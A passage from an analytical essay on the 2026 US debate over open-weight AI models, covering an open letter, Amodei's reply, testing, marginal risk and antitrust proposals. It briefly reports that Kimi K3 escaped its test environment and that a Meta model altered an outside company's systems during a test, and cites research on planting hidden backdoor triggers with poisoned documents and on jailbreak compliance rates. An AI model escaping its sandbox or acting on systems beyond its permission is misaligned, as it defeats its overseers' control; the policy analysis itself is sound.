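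A fair legal procedure may not be enough if officials can skip it. The second law in the Pentagon case normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before the government acts against it, but Hegseth claimed urgency and acted first. Lin saw no urgency in similar facts, but the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's claim, citing the war with Iran that began within days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A suspension that expires automatically would protect companies better than a right to be heard that officials can waive.

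Customers would also need the right to challenge an order. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June and wanted its best model back online, so it had strong reasons to accept the government's terms instead of fighting them. Its users might not have accepted those terms.

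## The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Six weeks after the government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, many American technology companies feared that the government would restrict open-weight models next. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days later. He also opposed a ban but disagreed with the signatories about safety.

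Anthropic did not sign the letter. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and OpenClaw, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a web page that reproduces the letter.

### What Washington was considering

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come out earlier that month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built it partly through improper distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility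 of sanctions against Chinese companies that used improper distillation, and that Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models. Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

The harshest of these ideas have gone nowhere so far.

| Proposal | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban American companies from using Chinese open models | No ban; the administration is considering making companies disclose their use |
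| Sanction Chinese developers over distillation | None by mid-October |
| Keep Chinese models out of government work | Bills in both houses of Congress, not yet law by mid-October; two House committee chairs urged the administration to act in November |
| Test the most capable models before release | The White House left open weights out of its voluntary tests |
| Tighten controls on chips | A new rule in November on renting American chips remotely |

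According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the House bill would also bar federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, so an American company could lose government customers because of the model it chose. The Senate's defence bill, Zhou writes, would extend its restrictions to models substantially derived from Chinese ones.

Government support for American open models has grown. Congress advanced a bill in September to promote them and to publicise the risks of foreign rivals, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A White House official told Reuters in November that the administration strongly supported open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. That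 support could change after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what the new majority would do about AI.

Amodei gave a good reason to reject a ban on business use. The ban would mostly stop harmless users, because criminals who want to misuse a downloaded model are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American companies.

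### Attackers and defenders

The letter's signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. Amodei replied that he didn't accept that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signatories had not made so strong a claim, but their argument depends on something close to it, because if attackers gained more from open models than defenders did, wider access would make everyone less safe.

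The two sides were mostly thinking of different dangers. The letter discusses attacks on computers and never mentions biology, which was Amodei's counter-example. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The first of those vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

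Software can be repaired faster. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* quotes an article by Dario Marino about serious flaws that developers quickly patched in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. But a patch protects only those who install it, and Marino cites research that found the firms most at risk of attack spend too little on defence. An open model helped Hugging Face, which had the staff and computers to use it, but a company that doesn't install free patches probably won't search its own systems with a downloaded model.

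Amodei is therefore probably right about biology, if a model can give the help he describes. It is less clear that any current model can, and the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. He didn't claim that Kimi K3 had this ability. His example is a reason to test strong models before release, and he presented it that way. In cybersecurity the signatories have a better case, at least for organisations that act on what they find.

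### Whether users can build better safeguards

The signatories also argued that open weights let a broad community examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. Amodei doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He pointed out that it is very hard to apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them.

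Researchers learn a lot from open weights. Most of what they know about how easily fine-tuning removes refusals comes from models they could download. Open weights therefore make safeguards easier to develop, but they also make it harder to ensure that anyone uses them. The comparison with open-source software is weak on this point. When volunteers fix a flaw in a web server, its owner wants the fix, but someone who wants a model to write malware doesn't want better refusals and can keep using the old copy.

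Inspection also has limits, because it may be impossible to find a hidden trigger in published weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant such a trigger in a language model. The memo says there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has planted one.

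Published models differ greatly in how well they resist attack. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Yet gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. An honest business that runs an agent on downloaded weights benefits from such protection because it has no reason to remove it.

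### Dependence on a few suppliers

The signatories warned that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, competition suffers and a few companies control essential technology. The shutdown of Fable 5 the month before was a good example of the risk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the shutdown made the companies' fear of government restrictions reasonable.

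Amodei agreed that open weights give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He didn't respond to the argument about single points of failure. Among concentrations of power, he worried most about an authoritarian government, above all China's, having stronger AI than the United States. He said it didn't matter whether such a government's models were open, because it might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

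He is right that publishing weights would not stop a government from building a secret model. But an American company or official could also misuse exclusive access. Neither text discusses a coup or anything like it, and the letter is mainly about market dependence, which open weights address fairly directly.

They are only a partial one, because users also need chips. Venzke (2024), in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach*, warned that concentration elsewhere in the market could cancel out the competition that open weights create. Nvidia, which led the campaign for the letter, is the dominant supplier of AI chips. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in other countries (BIS 2026). The rule moves American policy towards what Amodei wanted and gives Washington more say over who can train and run large models.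 Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls still work after a developer has published the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint.

### What should decide which models to test

Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from startups and universities. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Neither side assumed that a model is dangerous because its weights are public, but they disagreed about how much evidence is needed before the government acts. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable when a hosted model has a minor fault that the host can correct, but it is a poor rule for weights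 that could help someone start a pandemic, because nobody can recall them once the harm has occurred.

By contrast, White House officials told AI companies on 4 August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Tech Policy Press objected that open and closed models can misbehave in the same way. Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, whose closed predecessor altered an outside company's systems during a test. Under the exemption, the new version would get less scrutiny than a closed model, even though Meta couldn't withdraw the weights once they were published.

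The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the decision by arguing that people modify open models so quickly that a test of the original could be out of date within days, and that the cost of testing would favour the largest companies. OpenAI partly answered the first objection when it retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and tested that version. Amodei's exemption for less capable models answers much of the second, although a small company with a very capable model would still have to pay for testing.

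Capability should determine which models are tested, but the response to the results should also depend on how the model is released. If a hosted model gets a worrying score, the host can still add safeguards after release, whereas a publisher of weights has to be satisfied that the model is safe enough beforehand. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophes. The letter's signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but didn't say what a developer should do if a test showed that a model was too dangerous to publish.

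### What each side had to gain

Startups mostly want cheap models, while Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's sales. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, adds that Nvidia could profit even when American businesses run Chinese models. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models and signed the letter. Palantir, another signatory, is working with Nvidia on open-weight models for government agencies.

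Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its prices. AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that two of Amodei's proposals, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would protect the investment in training that companies like his make.

These interests predict the two sides' positions only roughly. On the day the letter appeared, Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the closed-model companies that had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed. Amodei rejected a ban that he acknowledged would have protected American AI companies from competition. People usually deserve more trust when they argue against their own interest, although Amodei may also have wanted to calm an industry that was angry with Anthropic.

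Nvidia's signature is no evidence about safety if the company would oppose restrictions whether or not they made people safer. The same applies to Anthropic's support for chip controls. But the time it takes to repair a website or manufacture a vaccine doesn't depend on which company profits. A commercial interest is a reason to check a company's facts and look for what it has left out. The signatories left out biology, and Amodei left out what happens to customers when a supplier goes offline.

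### Marginal risk applies to both dangers

OpenAI defended gpt-oss partly on grounds of marginal risk, meaning the extra harm people would suffer if a developer published a model than if it didn't. The comparison matters because criminals already have search engines, textbooks and other models. ComplexDiscovery traces the idea's influence on policy to a brief that Rishi Bommasani and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton published in December 2023.

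The benefit of spreading power, like the risk, should be measured against what existing open models already provide. A model well behind the best open one gives criminals little they don't already have, and it does equally little to reduce anyone's dependence on a few suppliers. A model at the frontier adds more danger and also reduces that dependence more. Defenders of open release therefore can't claim both that a model is too weak to add any danger and that it breaks the leading companies' hold on AI.

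Suppose a company starts selling access to a hosted model with a new and dangerous ability, and defenders immediately begin using it to prepare. If the company keeps the weights private, a competitor will publish an equally capable open model after 12 months. For simplicity, assume attackers can't use the hosted model. The numbers are invented.

| New ability | Company publishes the weights after | Defenders need | Extra months of exposure to attack | Months by which outsiders get their own copy sooner |
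|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond existing open models | Any time | – | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking | 0 months | 4 months | 4 | 12 |
| Hacking | 6 months | 4 months | 0 | 6 |
| Hacking, with slow defenders | 6 months | 9 months | 3 | 6 |
| Biology | 0 months | 24 months | 12 | 12 |
| Biology | 6 months | 24 months | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, attackers have the model for 18 months, from month 6 until defenders are ready in month 24. They would have had the competitor's model for 12 of those months anyway, so publishing adds 6.

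For hacking, a six-month delay removes the extra exposure if defenders are quick, and outsiders still get their own copy six months sooner than they otherwise would. No delay achieves both for biology, because defenders aren't ready before the competitor's model arrives, so every month of earlier access is also a month of extra exposure. A month in which anyone could start a pandemic is also far more dangerous than a month of extra hacking.

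The delay helps only if defenders can use the hosted model in the meantime, so it matters whom Anthropic and OpenAI admit to their security programmes. Defenders may also have less time than the table assumes. According to the Manhattan Institute memo, open models' lag on hacking tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the competitor in the example needed only six months, a company that waited six months would add nothing to either danger or independence.

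The result of the subtraction can also differ between users. If Congress bars federal contractors from using Chinese models, an American open model slightly weaker than Kimi K3 would give those contractors much more independence but add almost nothing to what criminals can do.

### Release after an independent evaluation

One compromise is to let developers publish the weights of strong models only after someone else has tested the models. In 2024 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed moving in stages from a monitored API to open weights as the evidence allows, according to SmarterX. The stages would give defenders the preparation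 time assumed in the table.

In the invented example, a good evaluator would approve the hacking model after a few months and hold back the biology model. It would have to test a copy without refusals, know roughly how long defenders need, and have the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI because CAISI couldn't block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An agency too understaffed to meet its deadlines would then let models through by default.

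If an evaluator can block releases, an administration could use that veto to punish a company it disliked or to keep a strong model from its opponents. Published criteria, written reasons and quick review by a judge would reduce this danger. Without them, the evaluation would protect against misuse by giving the state more control over access.

The other weakness is that American rules don't bind Moonshot. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it shares that interest. DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights show that at least one Chinese developer accepts the principle. Until others do, a strict American test will sometimes hold back a model whose Chinese equivalent is already available. An evaluator who considered marginal risk would approve that model, but would also let the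 least careful developer set the standard.

Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement is voluntary, and an auditor whom a company hires is in a weaker position to oppose a release than a public agency with a veto.

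### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, propose granting this protection on the condition that the companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent evaluation.

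A schedule would solve a problem for businesses, which can't plan around occasional American releases. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. Regular American releases would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, and competition between the companies that host the models would keep prices down.

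The trade works only if AI companies need the antitrust protection. Just Security reports that antitrust law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any company with a concern. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". If the Justice Department issues clear guidance, as it is reportedly considering, companies could get most of what they want without publishing anything.

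The exemption could also make concentration worse. Sharing details of an attack doesn't harm competition, but agreeing on when to release models or how fast to develop them could let the leading companies shut out smaller ones. The exemption would have to cover the first and exclude the second, even though some people who worry about safety want companies to slow down together.

If a company keeps its antitrust protection after a model fails its evaluation, it has little reason to make its next open model safe enough to pass. If it loses the protection, it has a reason to press for an easy test. A sensible rule would let the company publish a weaker model instead, which would preserve the schedule.

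Gupta and his co-authors aim to increase competition below the frontier, so their trade would reduce market dependence much more than the danger that a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves. They acknowledge that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. *Position* (2025) proposes a different obligation, under which companies would publish a much smaller version of each frontier model after a set delay, trained on the same data and for the same objectives. Researchers could study the smaller model for clues about the larger one's faults, with less risk of misuse, but it would be too weak to replace the larger model for anyone who had lost access to it.
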